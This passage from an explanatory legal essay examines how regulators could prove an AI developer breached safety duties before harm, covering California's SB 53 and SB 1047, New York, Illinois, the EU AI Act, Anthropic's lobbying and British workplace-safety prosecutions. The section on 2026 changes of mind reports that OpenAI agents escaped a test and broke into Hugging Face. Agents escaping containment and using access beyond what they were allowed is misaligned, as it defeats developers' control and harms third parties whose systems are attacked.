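# Proving that an AI developer breached its safety duty before any harm occurs

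## What does a regulator have to prove when no one has been harmed?

A safety duty is a legal obligation to take care over, or reduce, the risks that one's activity creates. Failing to meet that duty is a breach, whether or not harm follows. A building firm is in breach as soon as it sends workers into a deep, unsupported trench, even if the walls hold. Agencies that regulate workplaces, banks and medicines routinely use pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties or court orders for a breach that has not yet caused harm.

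This problem is new for AI. Since 2024 the European Union and three American states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The state laws concern catastrophic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition, as archived in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. A regulator that acts early to prevent such an incident has to prove that the developer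 was careless without the best evidence of carelessness, which is the incident itself.

In most of the new laws, safety frameworks and dangerous-capability evaluations, which developers already produce, take the place of proof of harm. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do about them. It typically names the capabilities that would worry the company, sets a threshold for each, and lists the safeguards the company will add if a model crosses one. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could help cause severe harm. Testers might ask the model to solve a virologist's laboratory problems or have it try to break into a mock corporate network.

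### Duty, breach, causation and harm

In an ordinary negligence claim, a person suing for compensation has to prove four things: that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused a loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies. The family would have to show that the developer owed the patient a duty, that its safeguards were inadequate, and that better safeguards would have stopped this attacker, who might have used another company's model instead. A patient at another hospital that was equally exposed but never attacked would have no claim.

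A negligence claim requires harm because its purpose is to compensate for it. A regulator acts to change or punish conduct, so a legislature can write a statute that requires proof of only duty and breach. Not every statute does this, so whether the regulator must also prove causation and harm depends on the statute's wording.

A regulator that doesn't have to prove harm or causation has a shorter case to make, but breach itself can be hard to prove. Under a duty of reasonable care, the regulator must show that a risk was foreseeable, that a precaution would have reduced it, that the defendant didn't take that precaution, and that a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the last element as an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Leaving out a precaution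 is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. Courts seldom do the arithmetic, but the formula shows which parts of a case about AI would be hard to prove.

Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and guards against a cyberattack that would do $1 billion in damage. Whether leaving it out is a breach depends on how much it lowers the probability of the attack. A reduction of one percentage point saves $10 million in expected losses, so leaving the safeguard out is a breach. A reduction of a tenth of a point saves only $1 million, so leaving it out is reasonable. Two experts whose estimates differ by a factor of ten, a small gap for an event that has never happened, would therefore reach opposite verdicts. After an accident, the probability is still uncertain, but nobody can call the danger imaginary, and investigators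 can usually work out which precaution would have prevented the accident.

### Four routes and their standards of proof

Criminal prosecution requires the strongest proof. The prosecutor must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, which English judges now explain to juries as being sure that the defendant is guilty. Britain prosecutes employers for exposing people to risk. None of the three American state laws makes unsafe AI development a crime.

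A civil penalty is a sum that a court orders a defendant to pay to the state, normally after the attorney general sues. The state must usually prove the violation by a preponderance of the evidence (the "balance of probabilities" in Britain), which means showing that the violation is more likely than not. SB 53 sets no standard of proof for the attorney general's suits, so California's general rule, preponderance, should apply. The Act does set standards for its whistleblower protections. An employee must show by a preponderance that reporting a danger contributed to, for example, their dismissal. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The safety provisions don't shift the burden of proof to the developer in this way.

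An agency can impose an administrative fine without filing a lawsuit, after investigating and hearing the company. American agencies mostly apply the preponderance standard too, but a reviewing court usually asks only whether substantial evidence supports the agency's decision, so a company that loses at the agency is at a serious disadvantage on appeal. New York's law makes limited use of administrative fines. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the state's Department of Financial Services, after notice and a hearing, charge a large developer $1,000 for each day it operates without a current registration statement or leaves false information in one uncorrected. This fine would not apply to a developer just because its model was dangerous.

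An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. To get a permanent injunction, the regulator must prove the violation to the civil standard and show why an order is needed. A temporary injunction may be the one that matters when a release is days away. To get one, the regulator must show that it will probably win and that waiting would do more harm than the order would. California courts have made the second point easier for public authorities to show since *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983). If an authority sues under a law that provides for injunctions and shows that it will probably win, the courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.

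SB 53 lets a whistleblower get a temporary order by showing "reasonable cause" to believe that a violation has occurred, a much lower standard than a preponderance of the evidence. But the Act gives the attorney general no matching power to halt a release. To halt one, the attorney general would need another statute, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful business practices.

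### Care, process and truth

Safety laws impose three kinds of duty: to take reasonable care or reduce risk, to follow a stated process, and to tell the truth about safety. These duties require very different proof, which is easiest to see by applying all three to the same facts.

Pellworth, a hypothetical frontier developer, has a safety framework that promises twelve evaluations before any release, including a two-week attempt by outside biologists to extract weapons advice from the model. In March, with a competitor about to launch, Pellworth releases a new model after completing nine evaluations. The biologists had four days. Nobody has been harmed, but the company's website says the model has been through the full programme of tests.

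If Pellworth has a duty to tell the truth, the regulator needs the web page, the test log, and some reason to think that the discrepancy between them was material, meaning it would matter to someone relying on the page. Pellworth's best defense is that whoever wrote the page relied on an internal summary that wrongly listed twelve tests. All three state laws excuse a developer's statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances, so the regulator will also want the emails as evidence of the writer's state of mind.

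If the duty is to follow a stated process, the regulator compares the framework with the log. It doesn't need an expert to testify that the three missing tests would have found anything. Pellworth can still dispute what the framework means. It could argue that the framework allowed it to shorten a test for good reason, or that a preview for 500 customers was not yet a "release".

Under a duty of reasonable care, by contrast, the regulator has to show that the danger was real and that a reasonable developer would have done more. The skipped tests are evidence of carelessness, but they are not enough on their own, because Pellworth can reply that the nine tests it ran covered the same risks, or that a filter on the model's answers would catch anything the biologists might have found. The regulator therefore needs experts, and probably access to the model so that they can run the missing tests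 themselves.

Suppose instead that Pellworth's framework had promised only one afternoon of testing, and that Pellworth had done that testing and described it accurately. The model would be no safer, and probably less safe, but the regulator could no longer show that Pellworth had broken its framework or made a false statement. It could bring a case only under a duty of care. A legislature that leaves out that duty makes its regulator's work far easier, but the regulator then has nothing to enforce against a developer that promises little and does what it promised.

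### Where the current laws fit

The three state laws have made that trade. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must write, publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, summarise its risk assessments for the state, and report certain serious incidents. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation for a missing or deficient document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a failure to follow the company's own framework. Each of these violations is a failure to follow a required process or tell the truth. No category requires proof that anyone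 was harmed, although most reportable incidents involve harm by definition.

The penalties also cover fewer developers than the duties do. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, but the penalty clause covers only large ones, meaning those above the revenue threshold.

The text of SB 53 gives little support to the argument in Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* that the Act's catastrophic-risk standard amounts to a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. "Catastrophic risk" is a defined term that determines what a developer's framework must cover, and no operative section requires the developer to keep that risk below any level. The phrase "due care" appears only in the legislature's opening findings, where it explains the Act's purpose and creates no obligation.

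Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, reads the Act the opposite way. Its paper *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could comply by publishing a framework saying it does essentially nothing about these risks. That goes slightly too far, because the Act defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a page that disclaims any such protocols is arguably not a framework. But the objection does hold for a framework with only minimal protocols.

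SB 53 deliberately relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends this approach, arguing that mandated transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

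New York came closer to a duty of care. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have required "reasonable protections" that appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm, according to the text on the New York State Senate's site. It also barred developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists among the main differences from California's law. A regulator could have used that version to act against the second Pellworth, the one with the honest afternoon of testing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after agreeing changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained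 of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that has the same core but adds an audit requirement. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor access to unredacted material, and send the state a redacted copy of the report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this as the first such mandate in the United States. The audit should help a regulator a good deal with a process case, since the auditor must describe any material deviation from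 the law's requirements. But it measures only compliance with those requirements, so a developer with a weak framework can pass.

The EU's AI Act is the exception because it imposes a general duty to reduce risk, whatever the provider has promised. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that presumptively includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, report serious incidents, protect the models adequately against intruders, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The Article does not specify how much mitigation is enough, but a voluntary Code of Practice fills much of that gap. The European Commission has indicated that it will concentrate on whether companies that signed the code adhere to it, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates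 AI Incident Reporting*. In practice, much of the European duty of care may therefore become a duty to follow set procedures.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" infringed the Act, so the Commission must prove fault but not harm. EU competition law uses the same phrase, and courts there have found fault where a company could not have been unaware that its conduct restricted competition. They also require precise and consistent evidence of the infringement and give the company the benefit of any doubt. Judges may well take the same approach to fault and evidence in AI cases. Article 101 also lets the Commission fine providers that give incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information, but this duty to be truthful does not cover what they tell the public.

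| Law | General duty of care or risk reduction | Enforcer and maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Attorney general, in court: $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | No (the 2025 text had one) | Attorney general, in court: $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
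| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | No | Attorney general, in court: $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Registration from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 55 and 101 | Yes, for systemic risk | European Commission: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; Commission fines since August 2026 |

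In the United States, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both preserve duties under other laws, so a developer still owes whatever care the common law requires. New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) states that the RAISE Act creates no right for private citizens to sue over violations, and a private negligence claim would still need a victim.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override state laws by passing its own (pre-emption), and SB 53 expressly gives way wherever it does. As of early December 2026, Congress has not done so. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 threatened to cut federal funding to states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* reports that Colorado, Utah and Texas narrowed or withdrew legislation, but that the order did not stop California, New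 York or Illinois.

Two drafts in Congress would override state AI laws, but they would require a regulator to prove very different things. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a House bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The GW centre describes its core as a federal version of the three states' regime, so the proof would still mostly concern whether a developer followed the required processes and told the truth. The Senate draft, which Stan (2026) described in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A federal regulator would then have to prove the kind of breach that New York removed from its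 law. Neither draft has become law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects any bill to need enough support to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

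## Why did California's lawmakers retreat from penalties before harm?

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, included the general duty of care that SB 53 leaves out. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024 to make developers guard against "critical harm", chiefly mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Until August 2024, the bill would have let the attorney general sue over any violation, even if it had hurt no one. A court could have penalised a developer for a plainly inadequate testing plan and ordered the developer to shut down or delete the model. Lawmakers removed most of this power to penalise before sending the bill to the governor, who vetoed it.

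### The August 2024 amendments

Wiener rewrote the enforcement provisions to address "stakeholder concerns about premature enforcement", according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Its author, Nathan Calvin, was then policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), allows a civil penalty against a developer for unsafe conduct only if the violation has caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or "constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The maximum is 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million to train, roughly the cheapest the bill covered, the maximum first penalty would be $10 million.

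The state would have had to prove that the violation caused harm, though not necessarily catastrophic harm. The alternative, an imminent threat, would also have been hard to prove. Under the earlier text, Pellworth, the hypothetical developer that cut its biologists' test from two weeks to four days, could have faced a penalty for the shortened test alone. After August, the attorney general would also have had to prove that releasing the model put the public in imminent danger, and the ten days of testing that Pellworth skipped were supposed to provide that evidence.

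The attorney general could still seek an injunction for any violation without showing that harm had occurred or was imminent, although the bill no longer named shutdown and deletion as remedies. Calvin reassured critics that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. That probably understates the attorney general's position, because SB 1047 expressly provided for injunctions, so the *IT Corp.* presumption in favour of public authorities would have applied.

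Wiener also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The earlier text required a safety protocol that, if followed, would give reasonable assurance that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text required the developer to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed such a risk. Under the earlier standard, a regulator could arguably have won by pointing to a gap in the developer's evidence of safety, because the protocol could not give reasonable assurance without that evidence. Under the final standard, the regulator would have had to show that a reasonable developer would have closed the gap. The August change therefore meant that scientific uncertainty would have weakened the state's case instead of the developer's.

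To judge reasonable care, a court would have considered four factors:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- whether the protocol and its implementation were inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models
- the quality and rigour with which the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm

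Under the bill, these were "relevant but not conclusive". A regulator could still have started by comparing the protocol with the test logs, or with other companies' protocols, before determining how dangerous the model was.

### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had asked for much of this. In a July 2024 letter to a California legislator, the company offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. It proposed "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", so that companies would choose their own precautions and the state would hold them responsible if they caused a catastrophe. Anthropic reasoned that such catastrophes were still hypothetical and that the industry was still working out best practice. It also objected to a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, because it considered the agency's penalty-backed guidance too rigid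 for such a young technology. The August amendments removed the division from the bill.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had suggested. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was "not certain of this". He still objected that the attorney general could use injunctions to enforce the entire bill before any harm had occurred, which he called "a vector for overreach". He also feared that the mandatory audits might bring back pre-harm enforcement, because auditors would have had to check compliance with every requirement, including reasonable care, under binding state regulations.

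Anthropic had reason to care more about injunctions than fines. A court order that delays a release by three months could easily cost a company more than $10 million if it is racing a competitor to launch.

In the same letter, Anthropic warned of a weakness in the kind of law California eventually passed. If the state required only transparency, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk nothing worse than public disapproval. Anthropic wanted tougher incentives as well, and suggested stronger liability, private regulators or insurance.

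### Should the state wait for harm?

The economist Steven Shavell argued in a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, that liability after harm works better than regulation in advance when companies know much more than the regulator about the risks they create. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm it might do, or might never be sued for it. Frontier AI meets both sets of conditions, which helps explain why people who agreed about the danger disagreed about the bill.

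Those who wanted penalties to wait until harm occurred argued mainly that the science was immature. Anthropic argued in its August letter that ways of reducing AI risk often looked more like research problems than established practice, and that companies were better placed than officials to find out which ones worked. A regulator that guessed wrong could make every developer spend money on a useless test. It might also discredit safety regulation in general, a danger Anthropic took seriously in the letter. Developers also can't easily tell in advance what a duty of "reasonable care" requires. Pellworth cannot look up whether nine evaluations are enough, and under pre-harm enforcement it could be penalized for guessing wrong even though nobody was injured.

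SB 1047's defenders had a good answer to part of this. The bill let each developer write its own protocol, so no official had to choose the tests. Waiting for harm also doesn't make the duty any clearer in advance. A court that hears a case after a catastrophe must still use the same immature science to decide what care was reasonable when the developer released the model, although it now knows which danger was real and which precaution to examine. The better argument for waiting is therefore that a state that acts early will sometimes punish a company whose model was safe.

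The argument for acting early starts from the size of the possible loss. Compensation cannot bring back the dead, and a company can pay no more than it has. A developer with $20 billion in assets and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage creates an expected harm of $1 billion, but its own expected cost is only $20 million, because bankruptcy caps what it pays. A $100 million safeguard that removes the risk would therefore be well worth the money to the public but would lose money for shareholders. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof", and raising its liability above $20 billion would not give it any more reason to buy the safeguard.

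Deterrence also depends on how likely the company thinks harm is. If its managers put the risk at one in a hundred thousand, they will act as if the expected cost were $200,000, even though a court might award far more. Managers who have spent years building a model, and who expect a competitor to release one whether or not they do, have some motive to believe the lower estimate of the risk.

Compulsory insurance is the usual reply to the problem of bankruptcy. An insurer with its own money at stake would inspect the developer and charge more for carelessness, which would put some pressure on the developer before any harm occurs. But the insurer would have to price an event that has never happened, and it could go bankrupt too. Another reply is that smaller disasters may come first, and a developer that pays $1 billion for one accident will take more care to avoid the next. That works only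 if a smaller accident does happen before one large enough to bankrupt the developer.

Deterrence alone is adequate for harms that a developer can pay for and expects to be blamed for. The largest developers could have paid for harm at SB 1047's $500 million threshold, but the harms the bill was written to prevent had no upper limit, and for the worst of them the case for waiting until harm occurs is weak. The amended penalties were too small to have helped much with this problem, but the injunctions might have helped.

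### The veto and the turn to transparency

Eight of California's members of Congress urged Newsom to reject the bill and called its concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed it in late September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their cost and size instead of by the risks of how people used them. He also refused to accept "a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who supported the bill, quoted this passage in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* and found it hard to reconcile with the bill, which mainly required developers to write safety protocols and follow them.

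In the same message, Newsom accepted penalties in principle, writing that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". So the veto does not explain why the state gave up penalties for careless conduct before harm. Wiener had already dropped most of them in August to win over critics in the industry.

After the veto Newsom convened a group of experts, and in July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener used its recommendations to turn SB 53 into a transparency bill. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Wiener's office, describes the approach as "trust, but verify". His office presented the bill as codifying voluntary safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. In September lawmakers weakened the verification by removing the audit requirement, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*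 reported. Newsom signed the bill that month. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

SB 53 is stricter in one respect than SB 1047, the bill it replaced. A large developer that fails to publish its framework, or publishes one and ignores it, can owe a penalty even if no one is hurt or in danger. Under the amended SB 1047, the attorney general could have obtained only an injunction for the same failure. California therefore returned to penalties before harm in 2025, but only for breaking duties to follow procedures and tell the truth.

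### Changes of mind in 2026

The retreat looked worse to many people after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A state official told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. In September, Wiener told Mission Local that events had vindicated SB 1047's supporters and that he believed the bill would have covered the attack.

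He has a good argument about reporting. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including through a model acting autonomously without a user's request. A penalty is much less certain. The bill's ban on unreasonable risk did not apply while a developer used a model only for training or "reasonable evaluation", and these agents were taking a test. The attorney general would instead have had to prove that OpenAI had neglected one of the duties the bill imposed before training, and connect that neglect to the break-in.

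Representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna argued that regulation belonged at the federal level. OpenAI, by contrast, asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how California could require outside evaluators, independent checks on safety frameworks, wider incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Some of these ideas came from SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The measures would give a regulator more evidence, but none of them is a general duty of care.

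Anthropic's position changed the most. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defended the earlier preference for transparency by arguing that nobody in 2023 and 2024 knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. "However, now the risks are clearly here," he wrote, and he proposed that government should be able to block unsafe models much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. A policy framework published with the essay (Anthropic, 2026) listed fines for deploying models "with inadequately mitigated risks" among the possible remedies. Such fines would penalize unsafe conduct before harm occurs, an approach the company had argued against two years earlier.

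The framework also offered a way around the immature science. Under one option, the agency could not act on its own assessment of a model's danger, but it could act if the developer had skipped a required evaluation, or if the developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. The agency would then have to prove what the evaluator found, which is far easier than proving the danger itself. The evaluator would still have to judge the danger, and Anthropic conceded that a mature profession of independent evaluators did not yet exist.

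A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately, and that Politico published in October, was more cautious. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the test for blocking a model as a foreseeable and *imminent* risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The word "imminent" had narrowed SB 1047's penalties, and it would narrow this test too. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon over the next two years poses a grave risk, but a developer's lawyers would deny that the risk is imminent. Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the text did not include everything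 the company wanted in law, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The company then said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five parts: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and government control over the pace of development. Amodei still opposes a general pause, but under his proposal the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A regulator could enforce that waiting period by checking dates in the developer's training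 records, without proving that the model was dangerous.

The proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). Wiener won a seat in Congress that month and will be able to vote on any resulting bill. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reported that he wants a strong federal regulator, compulsory testing and audits, and a kill switch, and that he opposes broad pre-emption of state laws.

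## Is exposing people to a risk enough to convict in Britain?

California's lawmakers largely gave up penalties for careless conduct that has hurt no one. Such conduct has been a crime in Britain for half a century under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which covers nearly every employer in England, Scotland and Wales. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, enforces the Act in the more dangerous industries and brings its own prosecutions in England and Wales.

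Section 2 of the 1974 Act requires an employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work. Section 3 requires it to conduct its "undertaking", roughly its business, so that other people whom it may affect are not "thereby exposed to risks to their health or safety". Both duties apply "so far as is reasonably practicable". According to *Proving the offence*, HSE's guide for prosecutors, this means the employer must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Section 33 makes it an offence to fail in either duty, even if nobody is injured, and the fine has no upper limit.

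The duties are also stricter than a duty of reasonable care. The prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the employer exposed people to a risk. Under section 40, the employer must then prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Whether a prosecution succeeds therefore depends largely on what counts as a risk and how a prosecutor can prove one when nothing has gone wrong.

### The Science Museum's cooling towers

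Inspectors found legionella, the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease, in two cooling towers at the Science Museum in London. People catch the disease by breathing in contaminated droplets, and cooling towers give off a fine spray. In November 1989 the arts minister told Parliament that the museum faced a charge under the 1974 Act (Hansard, 1989). Walker, in *Towards a Strategy for Preventing Legionnaires' Disease and Pontiac Fever*, lists a death and five illnesses at the museum that March, but the prosecution relied on the risk to people outside the building, not on anyone having fallen ill.

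In March 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum*, rejecting the museum's argument that the prosecution had not established any actual risk to the public. The court gave "risk" its ordinary meaning, the possibility of danger. It was enough that bacteria might have escaped from the museum's cooling towers, and the prosecution did not have to show that any had reached the street.

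Lord Justice Steyn, who gave the judgment, also had a practical reason. He said that reading "risk" as actual danger would cause a "substantial emasculation" of a central part of the Act (quoted in Brightmine's *Risk involves no actual danger*). He was thinking partly of sections 20 to 22, which let inspectors investigate a workplace, order improvements and prohibit dangerous work. Those powers are most useful before an accident. If the museum had been right, an inspector who found a contaminated tower might have had to wait for evidence of bacteria in the air outside before acting.

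This definition is too broad, since almost any business creates some possibility of danger. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, narrowed it fifteen years later.

### Lord Hope's caveat

In January 2003 Shaun Riley was driving a dumper truck up a ramp when it overturned and buried him under its load, killing him. The trial court fined his employer, Chargot, £75,000, another company, Ruttle Contracting, £100,000, and a director of both companies £75,000, according to *Lords' ruling confirms burden of proof lies with employers* (2008), a report in the safety trade magazine SHP. Nobody had seen the accident, and investigators never established its precise cause. They did find that Riley had not been wearing a seat belt and that nobody had provided training or safety helmets or carried out a risk assessment, as the law firm CMS notes in *R v Chargot*.

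The companies argued that the presumption of innocence obliged the prosecution to say exactly what they had done wrong. The House of Lords disagreed in *R v Chargot* in December 2008. Lord Hope, who gave the leading speech, said that sections 2 and 3 describe a result that the employer must achieve or prevent. The prosecutor has to prove that the employer failed to do so. When someone is hurt at work, the accident will usually be enough to raise that case, he said, because otherwise "there would have been no accident".

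Lord Hope then added a caveat, which matters more than the ruling itself for anyone who hopes to use this law before harm occurs. A case in which the risk has not led to injury "cannot be dealt with so easily". The prosecutor will have to name the particular risk and "identify and prove the respects in which there was a breach of duty". Asserting that a dangerous state of affairs existed is unlikely to be enough. When no one has been injured, the prosecutor must therefore provide much of the detail that Lord Hope had just excused Chargot's prosecutors from providing.

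Lawyers can argue about how binding this is. Chargot was about a death, so the Lords did not need to address cases without injury to decide it, and such remarks do not strictly bind later courts. Lord Brown, who agreed with Lord Hope, said that proof of specific failures was not a necessary ingredient of the offence. LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd (T/A Contract Services) & Ors* (2008), a summary from the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, takes the overriding test to be whether defendants had fair notice of the case against them.

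The two speeches are compatible if the caveat is about evidence. Lord Hope put it under the heading "prosecution practice", after defining the offence. On that reading, exposing people to a risk is still the whole offence, but where nobody has been hurt the prosecutor can prove the exposure only by showing what the employer got wrong. This is probably the better view, but it helps a regulator little. Lord Hope did say "necessary", and a prosecutor who could point only to a general sense of danger would very likely lose on either reading.

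*Drafting informations*, HSE's advice to its prosecutors on how to word a charge, is consistent with this. It quotes the caveat at length, then says that the charge need only specify the risk and, under section 3, the part of the business that created it. Further detail can go in a separate case summary. A short charge is therefore acceptable, provided that the evidence behind it is specific.

Lord Hope also narrowed the Science Museum definition. He said the Act does not deal with risks that are "trivial or fanciful", only with material ones, which any reasonable person would appreciate and guard against. A trial judge soon misread that last phrase and stopped part of a prosecution over an electric gate that had crushed a nine-year-old boy. He thought the prosecutor had to prove that the company which installed the gate's electronics should have foreseen the danger. In *R v EGS Ltd* (2009),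 the Court of Appeal allowed the prosecution to resume, holding that a material risk is one that is neither trivial nor fanciful. Asking what a reasonable person would guard against may help a jury decide whether a risk is material, but the prosecutor does not have to prove separately that a reasonable person would have guarded against it. The prosecutor also does not have to prove that the defendant caused the accident.

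The boy had reached through a 160-millimetre gap between the gate and its pillar and pressed the button that opened it. The Court of Appeal considered that fact and his death enough to require an answer from the company. A prosecutor who could show only that a child could reach the button, with no one hurt, would be in the position that Lord Hope described.

### A suspected leak under a Lincolnshire wood

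Exolum, which runs Britain's main network of fuel pipelines, was a defendant in that position. The facts come from the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Exolum Pipeline System Ltd v Health and Safety Executive* (2024).

In December 2016 would-be thieves drilled a small hole in one of Exolum's pipelines in woodland in North Lincolnshire. Diesel shot 30 feet into the air, and about 19,000 litres escaped before Exolum closed the hole with a clamp. The clamp depended on a flexible seal that would degrade over time. Exolum meant to replace the clamp within two years by cutting out the damaged section and welding in new pipe.

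On 7 March 2018, after heavy snow and a rise in the water table, contractors monitoring the site reported more fuel in the groundwater. A local resident had noticed a stronger smell. Exolum ran a four-hour pressure test, which was inconclusive, and senior staff discussed the problem by telephone the next morning. Their advisers thought the high water had probably pushed up diesel left over from 2016. Chemical analysis could have tested that theory, and those on the call asked for it, but the person responsible seems never to have followed it up. The other possibility was a leak at the clamp, which only digging could rule out.

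By this time the pipe held petrol at about 55 bar, enough pressure to drive it out of a hole at around 250 miles an hour. Exolum's policy for leaks, including suspected ones, was to take the pressure off the pipe and replace the petrol with something less volatile, such as diesel. The managers consciously decided to do neither. Exolum later told HSE that it had seen no clear sign of a leak and that this was a "validation dig" to prove there wasn't one. But the experts agreed that a validation dig is a physical check on defects that an internal survey has already found, and nobody had done such a survey.

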